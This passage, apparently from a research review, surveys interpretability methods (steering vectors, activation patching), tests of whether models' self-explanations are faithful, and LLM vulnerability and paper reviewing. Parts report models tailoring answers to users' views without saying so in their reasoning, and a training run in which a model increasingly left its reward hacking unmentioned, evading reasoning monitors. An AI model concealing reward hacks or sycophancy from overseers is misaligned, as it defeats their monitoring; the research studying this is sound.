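A vector can also contain more than the content it is named for. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) computed a moral direction by subtracting activations for 48 bad actions from those for 48 good ones. Altering activations along this direction changed how models rated the grammar of sentences and the prices of objects. In Qwen2.5 7B, the ratings became more accurate, with the correlation between price ratings and real prices rising from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, which suggests that moral content had been interfering with them. Subtracting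 the moral component once didn't work reliably, so Cho and colleagues subtracted it twice. Their results therefore show the effect of reversing the component rather than removing it.

Experimenters can test whether a change is specific to its target by also measuring attributes that should stay the same. Cho and colleagues asked for ratings of the size of animals, the temperature of American states and the wetness of weather. None of these changed, which rules out a general disruption of the models' ratings. But measuring only these attributes would have wrongly suggested that the direction was purely moral, so the controls also need to include attributes closely related to the target. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) computes a single score by subtracting the average effect on the other measured values from the effect on the target.

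Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, compared vectors for the two closest concepts they could find, Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarian ethics, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built each vector by subtracting activations under a neutral instruction from activations under an instruction to apply the framework. When the prompt asked three open models for one framework, they produced more of that framework's reasoning and less of the other's. But the two vectors moved both kinds of reasoning in the same direction by nearly the same amount. At the lower steering strength, between a fifth and more than half of the matched pairs produced word-for-word identical answers. In two of the models, nearly all of these answers differed from the unsteered ones, so both vectors had changed the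 output in the same way.

The reason becomes clear when each vector is split into a shared part $s$ and a distinctive part $d$:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

The distinctive part made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled the effect of a request to apply *some* ethical framework. Comparing these vectors with a random one can't reveal this, because a random vector contains no such request. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did pass the test, moving answers in opposite directions.

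This matters when injecting a particular fault into the code reviewer. If an experimenter subtracts activations for clean code from activations for code with an unsafe database query, the result may mostly represent "something is wrong". Subtracting activations for code with a hard-coded password instead would cancel that shared signal, but what remains may be weak. When Xu and Sun steered with the distinctive direction alone, at its normal size, they recovered only about a tenth of the effect of prompting, about as much as with a random direction as long as the original vectors. Steering more strongly recovered up to four tenths before the answers deteriorated too far.

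### Backup components

Removing a component can make it look less important than it is, because another may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", attention heads that start doing a task when the usual head is disabled. They cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an experimenter would see only the remaining 30%.

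Suppose either of two components, A or B, can set off the code reviewer's alarm. Disabling A alone changes nothing, because B still works. But if the experimenter runs the model on clean code and copies in A's state from a run on faulty code, the alarm goes off, which reveals A's role. If the alarm needs both A and B, disabling A stops it, but restoring A alone doesn't set it off. Heimersheim and Nanda call the disabling patch "noising" and the restoring patch "denoising". Running both, and patching several components at once, helps expose backups that disabling one component would miss.

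### Damage from strong steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed mathematically, for a simplified model, that steering in either direction makes next-word predictions worse overall. For small strengths, the loss grows with the square of $\alpha$, and they observed the same pattern in real models. They also proved that, as the strength increases without limit, a transformer's output comes to depend only on the steering vector, not the prompt.

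Experimenters can detect the damage by measuring prediction errors on unrelated text at each steering strength, and they can report results for a range of strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that as steering gets stronger, most words related to the concept become more likely and then less likely, with different words peaking at different strengths. A model might therefore name an injected concept differently at two strengths, even though the vector's direction is unchanged.

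A patch that damages the model can also look successful. In the Colosseum experiment, a common measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". A patch that breaks the model makes it less likely to answer "Rome", which raises this difference without adding any information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit separately.

### The right answer by an unusual route

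A patch may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, even when both original states were normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They add that some experiments by Lindsey and colleagues multiply feature values by up to 15. Such departures are harmless if they don't affect what later layers compute, but they may activate a route that the model never normally uses and that happens to produce the expected answer.

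Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden routes of this kind in four language models, so they knew which interventions had succeeded through them. Measuring how far the altered activation lay from normal ones did not help identify these misleading interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they tended to lie closer to normal activations than the genuine ones did. A better check was to restrict neurons in later layers to values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer, and see whether the result held. This worked well when the hidden route pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

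Liu and Chen applied the check to unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only for an automated search that they barred from using the direction that normally carries the information. An experimenter who searches many directions until one gives the expected answer therefore has more reason to worry about this dependence than one who copies a whole activation from another run.

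## Do stated reasons name the inputs that changed the decision?

When a model gives a reason drawn from its prompt, researchers can test the reason without looking inside the model, by editing the prompt and observing what happens to the decision and the explanation. A model with no insight into its own decisions could pass some versions of this test much more easily than others.

### Inserting a word

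Atanasova and colleagues introduced the counterfactual test in 2023. The experimenter inserts a word into the prompt and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the experimenter checks whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. An explanation that leaves it out counts as unfaithful.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 2 70B. The model read that four horses were pulling three people in a carriage, and was asked whether this supported, contradicted or left open the statement that the horses were scrawny. It answered that the statement was left open. When the experimenters changed "four horses" to "four joyous horses", the model switched to "contradiction" and explained that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. This is poor reasoning, since a scrawny horse can be joyous, but the explanation passes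 the test because it names the word that changed the answer.

A model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole prompt as its explanation, because the repetition will always contain the inserted word, whether or not the word mattered. Siegel and colleagues also object that the test treats effects as all or nothing. An edit that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% can count as decisive, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% counts as having no effect.

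Their *correlational counterfactual test* asks whether explanations mention a word more often when the word has a larger effect. They measure the effect by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the probabilities of the possible answers:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each answer before the edit, and $Q$ gives it afterwards. Inserting "joyous" produced a distance of 0.7. The distance would be 0.7 if, for example, "left open" fell from 80% to 10% and "contradiction" rose from 10% to 80%.

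The score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word. Because a mention is either present or absent, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CCT} = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{TVD}}_{M} - \overline{\mathrm{TVD}}_{\neg M}}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where the first average covers the edits that the explanations mention, the second covers those they don't, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the distances, and $p$ is the share of explanations that mention the inserted word. Suppose half of the explanations mention it, and the average effect is 0.5 for those and 0.1 for the rest. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the score is 0.4 ÷ 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.67. A model that repeats the whole prompt gains nothing, because it leaves no unmentioned words to compare with the mentioned ones.

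Siegel and colleagues ran both versions of the test on three Llama 2 models, inserting random adjectives and adverbs into three sets of questions. By the original test, the 70B model looked most faithful on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where it failed to mention a decisive word in 24% of cases, compared with 29% on sentence pairs like the one about the horses. But the correlation was only 0.08 on the multiple-choice questions, against 0.41 on the sentence pairs. The multiple-choice explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned harmless words nearly as often as decisive ones. The model probably picked up this style from the prompt, which contained twenty examples with human-written explanations.

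A correlation of 0.41 shows that the explanations depended to some extent on what had moved the answer, but it doesn't show that the model had any special way of finding this out. "Joyous" is the only word in the text that describes the horses' condition, so a person who knew nothing about the model's probabilities would also have picked it. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects could have passed a test like this whenever the real cause was obvious. The score also depends only on whether the word appears, so it misses synonyms and counts mentions that have nothing to do with the argument.

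### Letting the model choose the edit

In the counterfactual test, the model sees the inserted word before it writes its explanation. A more demanding approach is to ask the model which words matter and then change them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, did this in several ways. In their redaction check, the model blacked out the words it considered most important in a film review, to hide whether the review was positive. The same model then classified the redacted review in a new conversation, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. If it could still tell that the review was positive, the explanation had failed. The new conversation was necessary because a model that can still see the redaction request may answer "unknown" just because the request was meant to produce that answer.

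A model could pass this check by blacking out the entire review, much as it could pass the counterfactual test by repeating the prompt, although Madsen and colleagues did not see any model do so. They found no explanation method that was generally reliable. On film reviews, redaction worked best for Falcon 40B, while Mistral did better when it listed the important words and the experimenters removed them. Llama 2 did best when it rewrote the review to reverse its own verdict.

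Researchers still use the last of these checks, though these models are now several generations old. Madsen and colleagues illustrate it with a job application. Llama 2 70B rejected a candidate for a senior software engineering post. They then asked the model to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would accept the candidate, and it replaced a degree in biology with one in computer science. In a new conversation, the model accepted the edited résumé.

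In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) gave this task to ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, using film reviews and sentence pairs, and measured how often a model's proposed edit flipped its own answer. With task, model family and prompt style controlled for, each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in this flip rate. The models ranged from 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, or about six doublings, so this trend can't continue much further before the flip rate reaches 100%.

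A high flip rate is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem, because a model can achieve one just by knowing what good and bad reviews sound like. If it replaces "excellent" with "dreadful", nearly any competent reader will change their mind about the review. Madsen and colleagues similarly argue that a model that imitates human judgement well enough, both when it classifies and when it edits, will be consistent even if it knows nothing about itself. The results from Kalyvas and colleagues fit this explanation, because the larger models' edits also fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, though they take this to mean that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would need models that decide on grounds no human reader would guess.

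In one of their comparisons, prompting models to identify the key rationale before editing it made the edits smaller and closer to the human annotations, but less successful at flipping the models' answers. The instruction apparently led the models to pick words that a person would have chosen, even where those words had less influence on the model.

A successful edit also does not establish why the model made its original decision. The computer science degree was enough to get the candidate accepted, but ten years at a software company might have been enough too. In that case, it would be misleading to tell the candidate that the biology degree was *the* reason for the rejection.

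### Predicting the next decision

An explanation that describes how a model decides should also help people predict its decisions in cases that the model did not choose. Researchers call this property *simulatability*. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it for 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

In one task from Mayne and colleagues, a model reads a short description of a patient, classifies the patient as having heart disease or not, and explains its answer. A separate predictor model then predicts the first model's answer for a second patient from the same dataset, who differs from the first in at most two respects, such as age and cholesterol. It makes this prediction twice, once with only the first model's original answer and once with the explanation as well. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs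 of similar cases from seven datasets, which also covered diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors.

They report the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations remove:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The normalised simulatability gain is the share of predictors' errors that the explanations remove. If predictors are right about 70 cases in 100 without the explanations and 80 with them, the explanations have removed 10 of 30 errors, a gain of one third. The best models achieved roughly this. Across models, the gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

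Explanations might help for a reason that has nothing to do with self-knowledge. A sentence about chest pain might simply remind the predictor that chest pain is relevant to heart disease. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The percentages below are the share of errors removed:

| Family of the model being predicted | Its own explanation | Another family's explanation |
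|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Explanations from a different model, which had no access to the decision, gave predictors between 88% and 95% of the benefit they got from the original model's own explanations.

The remaining difference is small but appears in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues attribute it to privileged self-knowledge. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can consult that text when they explain themselves, which could account for some of the advantage. But the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage without writing out their reasoning.

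However, this advantage could arise even if a model doesn't register what settled a particular patient's case. A model that generally gives a lot of weight to cholesterol will tend to base its decisions on cholesterol and also to mention it when explaining them. A model from another company, with different habits, would more often mention something else. The advantage therefore shows that a model's decisions and explanations have a common source, but that source may be its general views about heart disease. The experimenters also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, and an explanation that comes first can influence the answer it is supposed to explain. A stricter test would focus on patients for whom the model departed from its usual habits and check whether its explanation reflected the departure.

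### Hints in written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Siegel and colleagues point out that such reasoning can be faithful in a way that an explanation written afterwards can't, because the answer may causally depend on it. But reasoning that affects the answer can still leave out something else that affected it.

Turpin and colleagues tested for such omissions in 2023 by adding a biased hint to a question and, when the model's answer changed, checking whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Chen and colleagues used the same method in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. The method resembles the counterfactual test, where a random adjective could push the answer in any direction, but with a hint the experimenter knows in advance which answer it should produce.

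Mayne and colleagues object that these tests stop working as models improve, because once a hint no longer misleads a model, there is no changed answer to examine. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used signs of what the user believes, which a capable model may still have some reason to follow. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the material showed that the user was liberal or conservative. Other scenarios concerned the user's ethical views or level of expertise.

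They varied where the cue appeared and how explicit it was. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as one that retrieves somebody's emails. The cue was either a summary that stated the preference outright or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. One automated judge read only the reasoning and recorded whether it stated a decision to tailor the answer. This standard is stricter than checking whether the reasoning mentions the user's politics, because reasoning that mentions them once and then argues for the matching side doesn't meet it. Another automated judge read only the answer and recorded whether it took the user's side.

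In all 15 models tested, the reasoning was less likely to record the decision to tailor the response when the preference came from a tool result than when it came from a user message. It was also less likely to record the decision when the model had to infer the preference than when the preference was stated. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Misunderstanding the cues doesn't seem to be the main reason. Eleven of the models also read the cues in isolation, and each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time. Among cues that these models rated as equally clear, reasoning still recorded the decision about 13 or 14 points more often for stated than for inferred preferences.

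Coincidental matches are harder to exclude. Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of the answers took the user's side. Since there were only two sides, a model that ignored the cue but always took a side could match the user about half the time. To limit this, Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the same model had not taken a side when it saw no cue. But a model can take a side on one run and not on the next for reasons unrelated to the user. If tool results influence models less, more of the matches in that condition will be coincidences, and the models' reasoning will seem to omit an influence that wasn't there. The dataset contains both preferences for every scenario, so one remedy is to count only the answers that change sides when the user's preference does.

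Asking for more disclosure had mixed results. A system prompt that told models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in unreported tailoring between user messages and tool results in seven models. In four of them, the gap narrowed mostly because unreported tailoring increased for user messages. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

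Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning would help an overseer. They gave another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the prompt and the answer, and asked it to score how far the answer had been tailored to the user. Adding the reasoning raised its AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and did not detectably raise it when the cue came from a tool. Even with the reasoning, the AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.73. The reasoning slightly helped a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, in every condition.

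### Training on the reasoning itself

Training can make a model stop mentioning an influence in its reasoning without removing that influence. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the training signal applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Google counted cases of reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut to a high score without properly doing the task. The share of these shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

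Over the same run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. A developer tracking the problem through the reasoning would have concluded that it was going away.

The reasoning probably became less explicit because the training signal applied to it as well as to the solutions. In a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This evidence comes from one small run, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

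Counting suspicious words also overstates how much less the model disclosed. The share of shortcuts it mentioned fell from about 89% to 64%, a much smaller drop than the 61% fall in suspicious words. The model probably still disclosed many of the shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words.

### Omitted causes and false ones

Hint experiments and the counterfactual test check for causes that an explanation leaves out. An explanation can also name something that had no influence. Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and its explanation is that the applicant's income is too low. This is true but incomplete if income and postcode both counted against the applicant, and false if only the postcode did. In both cases, changing the postcode changes the decision and the explanation doesn't mention the postcode, so an experimenter can tell the cases apart only by changing the income.

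The difference matters to the applicant because earning more would at least help if the explanation is incomplete, but not if it is false.

When Sadhu and colleagues changed the treaty article that models cited, the verdict often stayed the same, which suggests that the stated reasons may have been false. Mayne and colleagues found a clearer example in GPT-5.2's answer to a moral dilemma about a vehicle that would kill four men if it went straight on or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the principle can't have decided the choice unless the model's answer changed between runs for some unrelated reason. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma.

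The frequency of such cases depends on the definition. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model and in 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest rate they list. Omitted or false reasons could produce this result, but so could an accurate explanation of the model's first answer if its answers are unstable.

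When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the second person had a different education or occupation, while differences in race, sex or age had little effect. Although the dilemma might suggest that models hide social bias behind respectable principles, this was not the main pattern in the rest of the data. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the factors most relevant to a task. Explanations still helped least with moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of errors, compared with 43% for diabetes.

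### Are edits a fair test?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on changing the input are unsuitable for language models' explanations of themselves. One of their objections is that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the edit. Mayne and colleagues ran two models many times and calculated that a predictor that always guessed the model's most likely answer would remove 78% of the errors for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations removed only 36% and 35%, so random variation accounts for only part of the errors that remained.

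Removing a comma can also be enough to change a model's answer, but no sensible explanation would mention the comma. The decision was probably so close that almost any edit would have changed it, and the most accurate explanation would be just that. This is a serious problem for the original counterfactual test, which would count an explanation as unfaithful for omitting whichever random adjective happened to change the answer. The correlational version is less vulnerable because it gives little weight to an edit that barely moves the probabilities. Experimenters can also measure how often harmless rewording changes the answer, as Sadhu and colleagues did, and compare that rate with the rate for the real edits.

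A different problem arises when an edit has no effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models may still classify a text's sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment has been removed, presumably by relying on knowledge from training. They accept that this can be a sign that an explanation attributing the answer to those words was unfaithful. But it isn't always, because a decision can have more than one sufficient reason. If a review calls a film "a masterpiece" and later "the best of the year", the model may rely on both phrases, so that removing only one changes nothing. The backup components that hide one another's effects inside a network create the same difficulty. The experimenter can address this by removing both phrases at once, or by putting each one alone into a neutral review.

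Herrewijnen and colleagues still worry that edited texts are artificial. A model may refuse to answer a prompt damaged by editing, or it may respond to some hidden pattern in text that another model wrote. Mayne and colleagues avoid most of this by taking their second cases from real records, but their method works best for decisions that fit in a table and have a yes-or-no answer. They describe extending it to free text as an open problem.

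These objections are stronger against judging a single explanation by a single edit than against averaging over thousands of cases with suitable comparisons, and they don't remove the need for some test of this kind. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. An applicant who is told that a low income led to the rejection will expect a higher income to help next time, and we can test whether it would by changing the income and running the model again.

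## When a model reports a flaw, is it the flaw that is there?

To test a reported flaw by editing, an experimenter needs two versions of a document that differ only in the flaw. Programmers have already produced thousands of such pairs by fixing security vulnerabilities, since a project's records keep both the faulty function and the patched version. An experimenter can show each version to a model in a separate conversation. If the model raises the same concern about both, the concern wasn't about the flaw that the programmers fixed.

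A concern that disappears with the patch is harder to interpret, because the model may have reacted to something else the patch changed. Most patches add code, such as a missing check. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found that the patched function was the longer one in 87.5% of their pairs, so a program could do well by always calling the shorter one vulnerable. The experimenter therefore also has to check whether the report names the right flaw.

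### The same verdict twice

Cichoń and Dmitruk asked 68 models to judge 1,000 pairs of C or C++ functions. Each pair has a vulnerable version and a patched one. A model can judge both versions correctly, flag both as vulnerable, clear both, or flag only the patched one. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each outcome for four of the models.

| Model | Both right | Flags both | Clears both | Backwards | Both right minus backwards |
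|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 |

The difference in the last column is a fairer measure than the share of pairs with both verdicts right. Tossing a coin for every function would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models achieved, but it would also get both backwards in 25%. The difference equals the share of vulnerable functions a model flags minus the share of patched functions it flags, much like the specificity of the two document reviewers. Opus 4.8, for example, flagged 71% of the vulnerable functions and 55% of the patched ones. The difference is zero for any model that flags functions at the same rate whether or not the flaw is present, and it was statistically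 indistinguishable from zero for 37 of the 68 models.

Most published benchmarks use F1, a score that doesn't reveal this. It combines the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A model can reach 0.67 just by flagging everything. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the four models in the table, also 0.67, and the smallest difference between vulnerable and patched functions.

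Some of these pairs may be impossible to judge, since Risse and colleagues, whom Cichoń and Dmitruk cite, found that many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. Nobody has measured how well people do on the same pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a simple classifier on the models' activations. It typically ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one in 78% of pairs of nearly equal length, while the written verdicts of six models scored only 50% to 57% on the full set. But when the patch had removed code instead of adding it, the classifier fell to about 55%. It had probably learned to recognise added code, so its success doesn't show that the activations represent the flaw.

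### The right verdict for the wrong reason

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the flaw a model named with the actual flaw. They begin with a C function in which a call to `strncpy`, which copies text up to a given length, reads beyond the memory it should. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it blamed a later call to `sprintf`, which writes text without checking that it fits, and described the faulty use of `strncpy` as "good practice". This is a plausible mistake, since C programmers often hear that `sprintf` is dangerous and `strncpy` is safer. A developer who followed the model's report would rewrite the `sprintf` call and leave the bug in place.

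To find out how common such reports are, Lu and colleagues gave ten models 114 real vulnerabilities and their patches. One prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable, and a second also named the type of vulnerability to look for. GPT-5 compared each model's stated cause with one that human experts had verified. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with wrong reasoning. The rate was 34.6% with the first prompt and 26.1% with the second.

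Not all 725 cases are misnamed flaws. With the simple prompt, Grok 4 gave 128 correct verdicts, more than the number of vulnerable functions, so the total must include patched functions that models correctly called safe. GPT-5 was also somewhat too strict as a judge. People who checked a sample of its judgements disagreed with 9% of the mismatches it reported but only 1.5% of the matches. Models gave the correct verdict in 2,394 of 4,560 answers (52.5%), which is hardly better than chance because half of the functions were vulnerable.

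Every model reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the patched version in fewer than 30% of pairs. The remaining pairs include failures to identify the flaw as well as failures to recognise that it has gone. The result therefore doesn't show, as Lu and colleagues conclude, that a model that has correctly identified a vulnerability still misunderstands the patch more than 70% of the time. A model that identified 40% of the vulnerabilities and understood the patch in 70% of those cases would be right about both versions in only 28% of pairs.

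Lu and colleagues also changed the code around the flaw but not the flaw itself, for example by renaming variables or adding lines that never run. A content-specific report should stay the same after these changes. They used 100 small test programs and a score out of 100 that credits a reported flaw only if the stated cause is correct. The average score fell from 53 to 27 with the simple prompt, and from 62 to 48 when the prompt named the type of vulnerability. Some of the drop may be because the altered programs were harder to follow, which would affect human reviewers too, but the models' reports clearly depended on more than the flaw.

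### What the experts found in the explanations

Newer models have similar problems. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had two security experts read four models' explanations of 64 pairs. The vulnerable version in each pair had a use-after-free flaw, meaning the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. GPT-5.6-sol flagged both versions in 33% of pairs, Sonnet 5 in 42%, GPT-5.5 in 44% and Gemma 4 26B in 58%. These figures come from the paper's table, but the accompanying text gives "up to 80%", which doesn't match any of them.

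The models were much better at detecting that something was wrong than at identifying the type of flaw. The published rates imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions but named use-after-free in only 16%. The other three models named it in 3% to 13%. The naming rates may be somewhat too low because the standard vulnerability categories overlap. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) points out that a strict comparison can reject a correct answer that uses a broader or narrower label. Even so, the gap between 69% and 16% suggests that many of these reports were closer to a general warning than to an account of the flaw.

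A report can also name the right type of flaw in the wrong place. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a program calls a function that removes an entry from an index, but a misleading comment beside the call says that it removes the entry itself. A model concluded that the call released the entry's memory and reported the next line as a use-after-free. The call released no memory, but a few lines later the program did release the entry and then use it, so the verdict and the type of flaw were both correct. If a programmer repaired only those later lines, the comment would remain, and the model might well make the same report.

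In a larger experiment, Hu and colleagues tested six models, most of them different from the first four. Each model set out its reasoning in a fixed format, listing the variables involved and each point where the program reserved, released or used memory. An automated checker compared these records with the code. In 32.3% of 777 pairs, the records for the vulnerable and patched versions contained exactly the same errors.

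This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The two versions share most of their code, so a model that misreads a shared line will probably misread it both times, even if its verdict depends on the patch. Errors were also about as common when the verdict was correct as when it was incorrect, with rates within five percentage points of each other in every category. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. It may also be that many of the errors, such as leaving a step out of the record, had little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

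Training may encourage correct verdicts with wrong explanations. Li and colleagues report that rewarding a model only for its verdict leads to reward hacking, whereas having a judge check the root cause gives a more reliable training signal. Scoring the explanation also separates models with similar verdict scores. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite results from Li and colleagues' benchmark, which counts a pair as a success only if the explanation is also right. A small Qwen model succeeded on 7.5% of pairs and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 on 22.5%.

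### Flaws that survive the patch

Hu and colleagues found 103 functions labeled safe that all six models flagged, but only 37 vulnerable functions that all six missed. The same suspicious-looking code may have misled every model. The models may also have been right, because "safe" means only that a patch removed one flaw, and the function may contain others.

In one possible case from the experts' audit, Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of a Linux kernel function and cited a known vulnerability, CVE-2019-6974. Hu and colleagues count this as a mistake because they classify that vulnerability as an error in reference counting (keeping track of how many parts of a program still need an object), not as the use-after-free they were testing for. If both versions also contained the reference-counting error, Sonnet 5 named a real flaw twice but still missed the one that the patch removed.

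Lu and colleagues allow for this in their scoring. A model that flags patched code gets credit if its explanation raises a different legitimate concern or correctly describes what the patch does. They found 14 such cases in the 400 outputs they examined by hand. That sample contained equal numbers of matches and mismatches, so 14 in 400 isn't an estimate of the overall rate, but it gives little reason to think overlooked flaws explain most of the flagged patches.

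An experimenter can settle a single case by having someone check the second concern and, if it is real, patch that flaw too. If the model's report refers to the second flaw, it should persist after the first patch and disappear after the second. If the model raises the same concern about a version with neither flaw, something else in the code is producing it.

Models also have to guess when the experimenter shows them only part of a program. A function's safety may depend on a check elsewhere in the program, and Li and colleagues warn that models invent assumptions about code they can't see. In the audit by Hu and colleagues, between 19% and 34% of each model's responses contained unverifiable claims of this kind. Lu and colleagues let two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, search the whole project for context. The agents scored 78 and 81 out of 100 for correct reasoning, compared with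 70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without an agent. However, the agents may also have used stronger models, so the extra context may not explain all of the improvement.

### Errors planted in research papers

Published papers rarely come with a corrected version for comparison, so researchers who study automated reviewing create a flawed version by planting an error. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, compared two kinds of edits made to 133 papers on AI and language processing. One kind broke the paper's logic, for example by lowering a result in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 so that it no longer supported the conclusion, or by changing a claim about beating certain baselines into a claim about beating all existing models. The other kind left the content unchanged, for example by switching American spelling to British or moving tables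 to the end.

Dycke and Gurevych ran twelve automated reviewers on the original and edited papers, then measured how many comments concerned the soundness of the research, how positive each review was, and what score it gave. No reviewer reacted significantly more to the broken logic than to the harmless edits on any of these measures. To check that the measures could detect a good review, they also made artificial reviews that mentioned the planted error and gave a lower score, and the measures clearly detected these.

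But a review can name an error without changing on any of these measures, for instance if a comment about the error replaces another criticism. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a more direct test, which checked whether reviews of 115 papers from the same dataset listed the planted error as a weakness. The best system listed the error for 27% of papers, and three systems built on a large Qwen model did so for 15% to 21%. Some errors appeared in the best system's working notes but not in its final review, so a missing criticism doesn't always mean the system failed to notice the problem.

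Asking for the error's location makes it harder for a model to pass with a vague complaint. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) inserted errors that invalidated a central claim of a paper and asked models to rank the passages most likely to contain an error. The best model, GPT-5, ranked the right passage in its top three in 19.2% of cases and in its top ten in 39.1%.

More recent benchmarks give much higher figures. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints and had a panel of three models decide whether each review had identified the planted error. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies, so they weren't finding the errors just by objecting to everything.

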